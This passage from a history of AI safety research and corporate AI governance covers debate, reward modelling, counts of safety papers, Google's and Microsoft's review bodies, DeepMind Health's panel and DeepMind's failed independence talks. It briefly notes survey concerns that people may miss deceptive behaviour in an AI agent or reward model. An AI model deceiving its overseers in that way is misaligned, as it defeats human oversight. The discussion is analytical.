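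Debate remained mainly a subject for theorists. In the original version, the honest debater might need unlimited computing power to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) introduced a version in which an honest debater can win with a limited amount. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (November 2026) still had to analyse how superintelligent debaters would behave in the game, because Irving and colleagues had introduced it without a formal analysis.

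*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, treated the main difficulties of recursive reward modelling as unsolved. People may not give enough feedback to make the reward model accurate. They may also fail to notice any deceptive behaviour in the agent or in the reward model meant to keep it aligned.

### Whether the research advanced products more than safety

Learning from human feedback is the only one of these ideas that clearly changed commercial products. Delaney, Guest and Williams observed in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) that it began as a safety technique and also made AI systems more likely to respond helpfully to users. Critics conclude that the companies' best-known safety research was really product research.

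The researchers wanted safe methods to be commercially attractive. In their 2018 proposal, Leike and colleagues required that an aligned agent cost no more and perform no worse than any other, so that nobody would have a reason to build an unaligned one. Irving and colleagues wanted safe methods to compete with unsafe ones for the same reason. This makes sense because a company under pressure from competitors will probably drop a safety method that makes its product worse. But a company unconcerned about safety would also be glad to have a method that meets this requirement.

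The technique also let developers train systems for tasks, such as the backflip, for which nobody knew how to write a reward function. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2018 that ideas for safe AGI were not always clearly distinct from other AI research, and that many works contributed to both.

The companies' later publications fit the critics' view fairly well. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned 31 of them, or 39%, to improving human feedback, only one to deliberately creating examples of misaligned models to study, and none to keeping an untrustworthy model under control. Companies seem to publish most on safety research that also improves their products. This pattern could have other explanations, though. The human feedback category includes debate and other research on judging work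 that people can't judge unaided, which had no immediate commercial use, and companies may keep some of their other research private.

The criticism also fits some of the early papers much better than others. Nobody could sell a product based on the gridworlds, and a proof about off buttons had little commercial value when almost no learning robots were in use. Even the paper on human preferences reported results only on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, when no company was selling an assistant trained this way. The method's later success does not show that the paper was product research under another name.

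The critics have a stronger case about the effects. Human feedback made chatbots less offensive, which helped safety and the company's reputation. It helps less as AI systems start to do work that people can't evaluate, because people then reward whatever looks right to them. Debate and recursive reward modelling were supposed to solve that problem, but Delaney and colleagues judged in 2024 that debate was not yet developed enough to help with systems in use. The companies therefore benefited commercially from the early research well before anyone knew whether it would keep very capable systems safe.

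### Counting the papers

In 2020 Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, the most systematic list of safety papers from the period. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The database includes works that were motivated by concern about the safety of such AI, add something substantial on the subject, and are intended for other researchers. Riedel and Deibel did not judge quality. They included both technical research and what they called meta safety, such as forecasting and governance.

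The database was meant to be complete only for papers, books and similar formats that 17 organisations with a safety focus produced from 2016 to 2020, which came to about 360 items. It also has roughly 570 others, including earlier works and blog posts, which were collected less thoroughly.

DeepMind and OpenAI were among the four largest contributors of technical safety research, along with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute. They were the only major AI developers among the 17 organisations listed. Google Brain, Microsoft and Facebook were not on the list, so the 360 items don't measure how much safety research those companies did. An organisation got credit for a paper if an author gave it as an affiliation or thanked it for funding. Organisations shared the credit for a joint paper equally, even if one had done most of the work.

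Riedel and Deibel warned that measuring research this way had "massive" drawbacks. Citations show how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance. Papers on the edge of the subject, such as those on self-driving cars, have wider audiences and can dominate a list of the most cited. The number of technical papers also fell in 2020 at many organisations, including DeepMind and OpenAI. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop, though they suspected the pandemic, papers they had missed or a move towards blog posts. They therefore decided not to compare individual organisations' output from year to year, and the database cannot be used to tell whether either company's safety research was growing or shrinking before 2020.

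Later counts used different rules. Delaney and colleagues counted a paper if it appeared on the website of one of their three companies or if its first author worked there. They included only technical research on developing AI that was unlikely to cause large-scale harm, so they left out governance, which Riedel and Deibel had counted. Their first total was too low because an error in their code had excluded relevant papers. They ended up with 80 papers, fewer than a quarter of Riedel and Deibel's 360. Their count covers half as many years, three organisations instead of 17 and a narrower subject, so the lower total doesn't mean that safety research had declined.

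In 2026 another group used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. It classified 2,328 of them as safety papers, including only nine of the 2,701 accepted in 2019. Riedel and Deibel's figure averages about 70 items a year. A company's total in the conference count also depends heavily on the rule for assigning papers to companies. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of the safety papers but led only 42.

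The table compares the rules more directly by applying them to the six papers from 2016 to 2018. The second column uses the affiliations printed on each paper and ignores funding acknowledgments.

| Paper | Listed organisations sharing the credit | First author's employer | At one of the three conferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | OpenAI | Google Brain | No |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | DeepMind, Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI | DeepMind | No |
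| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | OpenAI, DeepMind | OpenAI | Yes |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | DeepMind | DeepMind | No |
| *AI safety via debate* | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* | DeepMind | DeepMind | No |

A conference count would include only one of the six papers, the one that contributed most to products. *Safely Interruptible Agents* appeared at a different conference, and the other four came out as preprints. Under the database's rules, OpenAI would get all the credit for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* because it employed one of the six authors, while Google Brain, which employed three, would get none.

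## Internal review committees and outside advisory councils

A company can employ dozens of safety and ethics researchers and still launch products they object to. Whether their concerns change its decisions depends partly on its governance bodies, which are the boards, councils and committees with a stated role in reviewing or deciding what it does with AI. Google, Microsoft, IBM and DeepMind all set up such bodies between 2016 and 2019.

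Some of these bodies only gave advice, often on general questions. Others reviewed particular projects and recommended changes. A few could stop a project over the objections of the people running it. Bodies with similar names could have different powers. Google had a "council" of executives that could block a product's release and a "council" of outsiders that had no such power.

To judge a review committee or advisory council, it helps to know who appoints its members, what information they see, whether they can block a project, whether they publish their findings, and who can abolish the group.

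| Body | Appointed by | What it saw | Power to block | Published findings | Who could abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's review panel (2016) | DeepMind | Nearly all the health unit's work | None | Yes, every year | DeepMind |
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Its founding companies, then its own board | No company's private projects | None | Yes | Its board, though any company could leave |
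| Microsoft's Aether committee (2017) | Microsoft | Questions and cases from staff | None, it advised executives | Rarely | Microsoft |
| Google's internal AI review (2018) | Google | Projects, products and deals | Yes, through executives | Summaries by Google | Google |
| IBM's AI ethics board (by 2019) | IBM | Products and contracts | Yes, according to IBM | Rarely | IBM |
| Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI (2019) | Microsoft | Uses it classed as sensitive | It could set conditions | Summaries by Microsoft | Microsoft |
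| Google's outside council (2019) | Google | Nothing before it closed | None | It planned one report | Google |

### Google's principles and the people who applied them

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against the contract that April, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates the start of the company's work on an ethical charter to 2017. Both accounts may be right, since the protest could have led Google to finish a document it was already drafting sooner and to add a section on weapons.

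Google's AI principles set out seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. They also listed four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google could still build technology with a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons exclusion covered only technology whose principal purpose or implementation was to injure people, so it did not rule out other work for armed forces.

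To apply its AI principles, Google created a Responsible Innovation team, which began with about half a dozen full-time staff. Google said in December 2018 that this team made the initial assessment in each review, and senior experts from across its parent company, Alphabet, advised on the technology. A council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. These executives came from research, product and business, so some of them had an interest in selling the products they judged.

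In 2020 Google published an account of one such review, which examined text-to-speech technology. The reviewers weighed better products and easier access for disabled people against the risk that someone would use the technology to imitate a real person's voice. They approved it for Google's own products, on condition that users consented and that the device had privacy and security protections. They refused to let Google release the models as open source, because others could adapt them to make deepfakes. The decision was sensible, but it's weak evidence that Google sacrificed anything, since keeping the models private also kept them from competitors.

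In 2019, a committee in Google's cloud division considered products for assessing people's creditworthiness. It concluded that such a product, built with the technology and data then available, could disadvantage people because of their gender or race, and Google did not build it. The committee reached the same conclusion when it looked again in mid-2020. After a second committee had also turned down many individual customers' requests for credit tools, the division stopped developing custom credit tools. Google gave up potential business through these decisions, although the only account of the deliberations is its own.

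That second committee had four senior executives, and all four had to agree before a deal could go ahead. This was fairly close to the veto that ethics staff asked for in Rakova and colleagues' workshop, but executives held this power, and they could pass disputed cases up to more senior executives.

#### How many cases

Google carried out more than 100 reviews in the first six months. It reported that most projects fit the principles, that it had modified some, such as research on lip-reading software, and that it had held back a few products, including general-purpose facial recognition. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, the Responsible Innovation team reviewed more than 500 projects in 2023.

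These figures show that Google's staff used the process, but not how strict it was. Google did not publish how many projects were refused or how many AI projects were never submitted, and in 2021 it still described employees as "encouraged" to take part. A low refusal rate might mean that the committee was lax, or that its reputation deterred staff from submitting bad projects.

A case from 2023 shows that reviewers could be allowed to describe a product's risks but not to stop its launch. In 2021, Google's executive council had decided that the company should not launch any large language model without a full review. Bard, Google's first chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, was reviewed, but The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two reviewers had recommended blocking its release and that their team's director, Jen Gennai, had removed the recommendation from their document. Gennai replied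 that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions, and that reviewers were not supposed to judge whether to proceed because Bard was an experiment.

### What lasted at Google

Google expanded the central team in 2022, according to its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*. In January 2024 it broke up the team. Gennai left the post, and about 90% of the staff moved to a trust and safety group. A spokesperson promised that the work would continue in a stronger form but would not give details, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. The move may have brought reviewers closer to the products, but it also ended the separate team that had run the process for more than five years.

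The list of excluded uses lasted a year longer. On 4 February 2025 Google removed it from the principles, including the promises about weapons and surveillance, without drawing attention to the change. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the removal, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that didn't mention the old promises. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, identified the deleted text from screenshots, and Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, used an archived page to show that the list was still there on 30 January.

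In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The text therefore keeps part of the fourth exclusion as a general aim but drops the specific promise about weapons. In the blog post, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, argued that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together.

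Hassabis and Manyika may well believe this, and a company can have good reasons for changing its mind in seven years. But to judge in 2018 whether they could rely on the pledge, outsiders needed to know what Google would do when keeping it meant losing business. By early 2025, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had recently agreed to supply American defence agencies or their contractors, so Google was turning down work its competitors had accepted. Fortune also noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but it does show that Google kept the pledge while few competitors wanted the work and dropped it soon after they took it.

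The removal also affected the internal reviewers, who did not control the rules they applied. A reviewer who objected to a weapons project in January 2025 could cite a published promise, but a month later would have had to argue more generally that the project was irresponsible. Internal review has continued. DeepMind, for example, has one council that evaluates its research and projects against the principles and another, led by Shane Legg, on extreme risks from AGI, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

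### Microsoft, IBM and the Partnership on AI

Microsoft set up its Aether (AI and ethics in engineering and research) committee in 2017, with Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, as chair. People from across the company served in its working groups on subjects such as bias and reliability. Aether advised Microsoft's leaders, who made the decisions, but Horvitz said in 2018 that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the committee's advice.

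In 2019 Microsoft added an Office of Responsible AI, which wrote rules for the whole company and reviewed what it called sensitive uses. Staff had to report a project if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. This is a better design than inviting staff to report problems they notice, because it tells them which projects to report. Microsoft later counted more than 900 submissions from 2019 to 2023, over 300 of them in 2023. As with Google's figures, the total doesn't show how often the office stopped a project.

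By 2019, IBM had an AI ethics board co-chaired by Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, and Christina Montgomery, the company's chief privacy officer. Its members came from research, legal and business departments. IBM said the board could make decisions as well as give advice. There is little public record of the cases it considered before 2020, so outsiders mostly had to rely on IBM's own account of how the board used that power.

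The Partnership on AI was a nonprofit separate from the companies that founded it. Universities, charities and civil-liberties groups joined later, and its board included people from outside the companies. It published research and recommended good practice. In 2020, for example, it was drawing on Google's model cards to develop standards for documenting AI systems. It had no right to inspect members' projects and no way to punish those that ignored its recommendations.

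One of the Partnership on AI's most critical early reports, in April 2019, warned against relying on software to decide which defendants to hold in jail before trial. None of the founding companies made COMPAS, the best-known product of this kind, so the report did them little harm. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned in October 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change how member companies behaved. That is one member's judgement, but it fits the partnership's design, since an organisation that depends on companies joining voluntarily can't easily demand something that would make them leave.

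Few people were behind these bodies, which weakens the case for counting them as separate signs of concern. Horvitz chaired Aether and was interim co-chair of the partnership with Mustafa Suleyman, who chose DeepMind Health's reviewers. Rossi represented IBM in the partnership. The bodies are therefore better evidence of what a handful of senior people wanted than of what the companies would have done without those people.

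### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind launched a health unit in February 2016 and announced a panel of outside reviewers at the same time. The panel was the most open governance body that any of these companies created, but it mostly reviewed ordinary software, because the unit's main product, Streams, didn't use AI at that stage. Streams was a phone app that alerted hospital staff when a patient's blood test suggested sudden kidney damage.

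The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had nine unpaid members, including Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and it elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as its chair. The members' names were public, whereas Google never disclosed who sat on the ethics board that DeepMind's founders had asked for when they sold the company. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had picked the panel's members personally, though none had worked with him before. According to the panel's first report (2017), they signed no confidentiality agreements, could speak to the press whenever they liked, and set their own agenda. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year to hire experts of their choice. They spent £59,315, and DeepMind agreed to pay the extra.

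The most pressing matter in their first year was the transfer of 1.6 million patients' records from the Royal Free hospital trust in London. DeepMind had used the records to test Streams. The reviewers hired a lawyer, who concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf. This made the hospital legally responsible for any breach of data protection, and the reviewers declined to comment further on it, though they criticised the original agreement as unclear. Britain's Information Commissioner ruled in the same week that the hospital had broken the law. Most of the public argument was about the transfer as a whole, which the reviewers' narrow remit had kept them from judging.

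DeepMind Health's independent reviewers were more useful on matters within DeepMind's control. A security firm they hired found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. DeepMind fixed some and planned work on others. The reviewers also recommended that DeepMind publish its contracts with hospitals, and it published the next two.

In its second report, published in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked how the unit intended to make money and warned that hospitals could be unable to switch to another supplier. The panel also asked what would happen if Alphabet ordered the unit to do something it had promised not to do, or if a new chief executive dropped the unit's commitments. It recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public promises reliable even where they were not legally binding.

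#### Whether to invite criticism

Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, reportedly objected to panels of this kind because they brought the company criticism. He was right to expect criticism. The reviewers said in two annual reports that "good enough" was not good enough for a company so close to Google, and journalists could quote them. A competitor without a panel faced no such reports, and may have looked better only because nobody had examined it.

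Suleyman had wanted the criticism. In the foreword to the first report, he explained that he had picked reviewers known for speaking their minds because DeepMind needed somebody "to yell at us". Suleyman and King (2017) noted in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that he wrote this before reading what the reviewers said about him. The criticism also made the panel credible. The panel's budget was trivial for a company owned by Google, so the real risk was what the reviewers might publish, and that risk would have been greater for a company with more to hide. If Google had followed Brin's reasoning and kept only panels that caused no trouble, outsiders would have learned almost nothing from them.

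By 2018, DeepMind had gained somewhat more influence over its review panel. The reviewers had asked for three-year terms, but new appointments were for one year at first. They also proposed that each member be paid £6,157 a year, because some could not afford to give so much time unpaid. DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final say on new members, and the reviewers agreed to give the company five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. These arrangements are common elsewhere, but together they meant that a reviewer who wanted to stay on needed the approval of the company under review.

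On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that its health unit would move to Google. Research Professional News reported that the panel would close. DeepMind explained that it had designed the panel for a British organisation and that the panel was unlikely to suit a global one. Julia Powles, a researcher at New York University who had long criticised the Royal Free project, told the Financial Times that DeepMind's promise never to connect patients' data with Google had been meaningless without a contract behind it (Murgia, *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*). The move did not by itself give Google a right to use the data for other purposes, since the hospitals' contracts still restricted that. But Alphabet had reorganised the unit as the reviewers had warned it could, and they had no way to prevent it. The health team formally joined Google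 in September 2019 (DeepMind, 2019).

### Google's council of outsiders

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider hard questions raised by its AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, named its eight members in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019):

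- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist who studied privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who had worked on ethics for many years
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of information
- Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of the drone company Trumbull
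- Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
- De Kai, a researcher in language processing

The members of Google's outside advisory council were to meet four times during 2019, beginning in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. In its announcement, the company gave them no power over any product and did not promise them access to particular projects.

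Within days, Acquisti wrote on Twitter that he was declining to join because he did not believe this was "the right forum". On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter demanding James's removal. Kowitt (2019) reported in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* that they objected to her views on immigrants and on gay and transgender people, and cited her opposition to the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. Hundreds of employees signed the letter, according to Bergen (2019) in *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Reuters (2019) reported in *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* that Gibbens's appointment caused a separate dispute because Google's staff had recently fought over military drones.

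Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. Piper (2019) first reported the closure in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. In a note now at the top of Walker's original post, Google said that the council could not work as the company had wanted "in the current environment", and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

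### Why the council failed

Many employees blamed Google's choice of members. Liz Fong-Jones, a former employee who signed the letter, told Kowitt that staff had been asking Google to involve marginalised people and its own workers in decisions about AI, and that Google had done the opposite. Floridi, who had not resigned, publicly called James's appointment a grave error. On this view, a better-chosen council would have survived. In 2020 Google started the Equitable AI Research Roundtable, a quarterly meeting with academics and leaders of community groups, which caused no comparable revolt.

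However, the roundtable had an easier task. Google wanted its council to offer diverse perspectives, and millions of Americans shared James's politics. Excluding everyone who held those views would have made the council less representative of the people Google's products affect, but including James lost it the trust of many of the staff whose work it was meant to guide. James wrote in The Washington Post that she had come to help and met with hostility. Google's explanation that the public climate made the council unworkable therefore has some merit.

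The hostile climate doesn't fully explain the trouble over the membership of Google's council, because DeepMind's health reviewers worked in one too and had no similar trouble. They began amid a scandal over patients' records and published their second report a few months after the Cambridge Analytica affair, when, they wrote, public opinion had turned strongly against the technology giants. But they had a narrow subject, and DeepMind had chosen them for expertise in fields such as kidney medicine and patient safety, so nobody had to decide whose politics they represented. A council on every ethical question that AI raises, at a company as large as Google, could hardly avoid that problem.

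Other critics thought the argument over members missed the point, since the council would have had no real power. The number of internal reviews supports their view. Google was carrying out more than 50 a quarter, so a council that met once a quarter could have discussed only a small fraction of them, and Google would have chosen which. This lack of power explains why Google could close the council in an afternoon without changing any products, but it can't be why the council collapsed. A powerless council is usually easy to keep going, and the employees who signed the letter plainly thought that a seat on it gave a person standing.

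The council might have survived with better members, but it would still have had no power to stop anything. DeepMind's reviewers were well qualified, had broad access and published their findings, yet their panel still ended when its owner reorganised. In 2017 they had considered asking a foundation, rather than DeepMind, to pay them. That would have made them more independent, but they would still have needed DeepMind's permission to see its work.

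## DeepMind's attempt to gain independence from Google

DeepMind's health reviewers depended on DeepMind, which depended on Google, its sole owner since January 2014. The founders had foreseen their dependence on Google and asked for promises as part of the sale. They found that these promises gave them little control, and spent about six years trying unsuccessfully to negotiate independence.

### What the founders asked for in 2014

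By the end of 2012, both Google and Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation, reported that the founders set two conditions: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but would not accept the conditions, so they sold to Google.

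If this is right, the founders gave up money to get oversight, which they would have had no reason to do if they didn't care about safety. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, gave The Guardian a similar explanation in January 2017. He had not been privy to the negotiations, but he believed Google's offer was not the best financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board.

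Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis, adds a less high-minded reason for turning Facebook down. In a talk published in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, he said that Hassabis went to dinner with Zuckerberg mainly to put pressure on Google. After Zuckerberg said how amazing AI was, Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3D printing, and Zuckerberg was just as excited about those. Hassabis decided that Zuckerberg wasn't serious. He could have rejected Facebook for that reason without caring about ethics boards, so the lost money is weaker evidence of concern than it first appears.

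### What outsiders could find out

The companies did not confirm the ethics board when they announced the sale, and the public learned of it from a leak to the technology news site The Information. Over the next three years The Guardian repeatedly asked about the board, but DeepMind would not say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had met.

In January 2016 Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well". He said it was an internal board whose main purpose for the time being was to educate its own members, so there was nothing major to announce. When The Guardian asked a year later whether DeepMind stood by this, the only on-the-record answer came from a spokesperson, who said that it took a lot of time to bring independent experts from other fields up to speed on AI.

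Nick Bostrom defended the board's slow progress. He said the board was meant for long-term questions, so doing it well probably mattered more than doing it quickly. He also couldn't think of another small group bought by a large company that had set up a way to regulate the buyer's use of its inventions. This is a fair defence of the delay, but it doesn't explain why the members' names had to be secret. Lucid.AI, a Texan start-up, had named the six members of its ethics board, and DeepMind itself had named its health reviewers.

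In October 2017 Suleyman said that the board dealt with ethical questions about AGI, which Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* described as a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook. This focus explained why the board had not commented on DeepMind's then-current work.

*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's March 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, claims that before the sale the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. The agreement stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, under the control of the ethics board.

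This contract had an obvious gap, even if a court would enforce it. The board would have no AGI to control until somebody had built a system and somebody had decided that it counted as AGI. Meanwhile, Google could reorganise the rest of DeepMind, as it did when it absorbed the health unit in 2018.

A wholly owned subsidiary also generally has difficulty enforcing a contract against its parent company, because the parent can normally replace the directors who would have to enforce it. The barristers may have found a way round this, for example by giving the founders rights of their own, but the text has never become public.

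Hodson based his description of the agreement on the account of one anonymous person familiar with it. A second source told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. The founders' long effort to replace the agreement suggests that it did not work as well as Hodson's source believed.

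### The meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room outside Elon Musk's office at his rocket company, SpaceX. According to a longer version of the New York Times article, reproduced in ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), the attendees included Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. The outsiders included Musk, the investor Reid Hoffman and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied risks to humanity's existence.

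DeepMind's founders told the group that they were pressing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that AI could cause an explosion of disinformation and that the public would blame Google for taking people's jobs. He argued that Google would have to share its wealth through a basic income for people who could no longer find work. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

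The board never met again, according to the same article.

The board's membership would have caused trouble even if Page and Schmidt had been more worried. Three of the people at the meeting ran the company that the board was supposed to restrain. Musk and Hoffman were outsiders, but four months later both were backing OpenAI, a direct competitor. Overseers need to see confidential research, which DeepMind could hardly show to people about to fund a rival. Musk and Page had also quarrelled bitterly about AI at Musk's birthday party only weeks before the meeting.

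Published accounts disagree about what happened to the board. Silicon Republic reported in 2017 that it had been convened in early 2016, a date probably taken from Hassabis's first public mention of it. If the New York Times reporters' sources were right, the board had already held its only meeting by the time he said it was progressing well. He may have expected to revive it, but anyone who took his answer as a sign of active oversight would have been misled, with no way to find out.

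Suleyman still spoke of the board as a working body in 2017, and Hodson's source described its membership in the present tense in 2019. Perhaps the board continued to exist on paper, or the companies had replaced its members. The Times had three sources for the meeting, so its date and setting are fairly secure, but the board's status afterwards is uncertain.

### A board of nine

In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, which could hold other businesses separately from Google. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to be one of them. Some senior executives opposed this, including Ruth Porat, Alphabet's finance chief. They considered AI too important to separate from Google, which was also DeepMind's only customer.

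Mallaby's book describes a plan for a new board with three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside. If each director had one vote and decisions required a simple majority of five, either side would need the support of at least two outside directors to win a dispute with the other.

That would have been a large change for Google, which could settle any disagreement with its subsidiary by itself. It would also have limited DeepMind's founders, who could not have outvoted the other members. Much would have depended on who chose the outsiders, because Alphabet could in practice have had six of the nine seats if it appointed them.

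The two sides got as far as a term sheet in 2016, but then Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal for lawyers to turn into full contracts, and most of its terms are usually not binding.

Pichai's position was different from that of Page, who ran Alphabet and whom Hodson called a sympathiser at the highest level. Pichai was responsible for Google's products and increasingly relied on AI to improve them. Under the plan, he might have had to negotiate for research that his company already paid for. *Book review*, a reader's discussion of Mallaby's book posted on the forum LessWrong, reports considerable tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017. The reviewer thought Pichai sounded "a bit myopic" about AI's potential, and that Google's founders understood it better but were no longer active enough to make up for this. Pichai may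 have been short-sighted, but a chief executive who thought AI was extremely valuable would have had an even stronger reason to object.

### The threat to leave

According to Mallaby, DeepMind's leaders also had a plan to leave Google with $5 billion of outside money, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion towards it.

Google had reason to take this seriously. Hodson thought the loyalty of DeepMind's researchers was one of Hassabis's main sources of power over Google. If enough of them left with him, Google would keep little more than DeepMind's well-known name and its London office. Google preferred to have them working for it at arm's length than to lose them to Facebook or Apple.

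The plan had weaknesses too. Hoffman's pledge covered only a fifth of the money. Google owned the company and supplied its computing power, so anyone who left would have had to replace much of what they relied on before they could continue. Investors who put in billions would probably also have expected a return, and the founders might have ended up with several commercial owners instead of one.

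According to the version of the Times article carried by ABS News Service, when DeepMind's founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised the salaries and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with all their money from the sale.

Mallaby's account suggests that Google did not simply pay the founders to give up on independence, because the negotiations continued and nearly succeeded the following year. The founders could have accepted the money and still expected to get their independence.

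### The "global interest company"

In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders were confident enough to tell their staff that it would become a "global interest company", although they did not yet have a final agreement.

No such category exists in British law. They had in mind a company limited by guarantee, a legal form used by many British charities, clubs and professional bodies. Such a company has members but no shares. Each member guarantees to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, towards the company's debts if it closes. The members usually elect the directors, as shareholders would, but have no stake they could sell.

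| | Wholly owned subsidiary | Typical company limited by guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the final vote | The parent company | The members |
| Who can dismiss the directors | The parent company | The members, by majority vote |
| What happens to profits | The parent can take them | The company keeps them for its stated purpose |
| Can someone buy control? | Yes, by buying the shares | Not by buying shares, because there are none |

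If Alphabet wanted to use one of DeepMind's systems for a purpose that DeepMind's directors and the outsiders all considered dangerous, it could, as the owner, replace the directors who objected. If it instead held three of the nine board seats, it would lose the vote six to three. It would keep only the rights it had negotiated by contract, such as a licence to use particular research.

The legal form alone could not have transferred control. If Alphabet had been the company's only member, it could have dismissed the whole board, even though the company had no shares. Transferring control would have required independent members as well as independent directors.

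DeepMind also needed money that Google couldn't easily withdraw. If it had to ask Google for its budget every year, it would listen to Google no matter who sat on its board. Mallaby reports that the two sides reached an agreement in 2018 that included $15 billion of funding, almost 23 times DeepMind's loss in 2019. That much money could have kept DeepMind going through many disagreements with Google, provided that the contract obliged Google to pay.

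Like Mallaby, the journalist Parmy Olson says that Google agreed. In *AI’s Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, a summary of her own book on the subject published by Next Big Idea Club, she writes that Hassabis got Google to accept that DeepMind would become something like a non-governmental organisation. Mallaby and Olson may have spoken to some of the same people, so her account is not fully independent confirmation, but it makes the 2018 agreement harder to dismiss as wishful thinking by one side.

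### How the talks ended

The agreement collapsed before it took effect. In December 2019 Page, DeepMind's most powerful sympathiser, stepped down, and Pichai, who had objected to the plan, became chief executive of Alphabet as well as Google. The change of leadership probably hurt DeepMind's chances, but it doesn't by itself show why the deal failed.

DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over, and Olson reported it in The Wall Street Journal the next month. The options had included a partial spin-out, according to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). The Verge's summary of Olson's report, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), gives each side's reasoning. The founders had suggested a nonprofit's legal structure because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what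 they were trying to build. Google replied that this made no sense when it had invested so much in DeepMind.

Both arguments are reasonable, and neither refutes the other. Google had paid for nearly everything, and its shareholders could fairly have asked why it was giving the results away. But the founders argued that AGI would be too important to belong to whoever had paid for it. They had in effect said this before Google bought the company.

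Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members were mostly senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work instead. In 2014, seven years earlier, the founders had asked for an independent board to oversee what Google did with AGI. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

### Whose recollections these are

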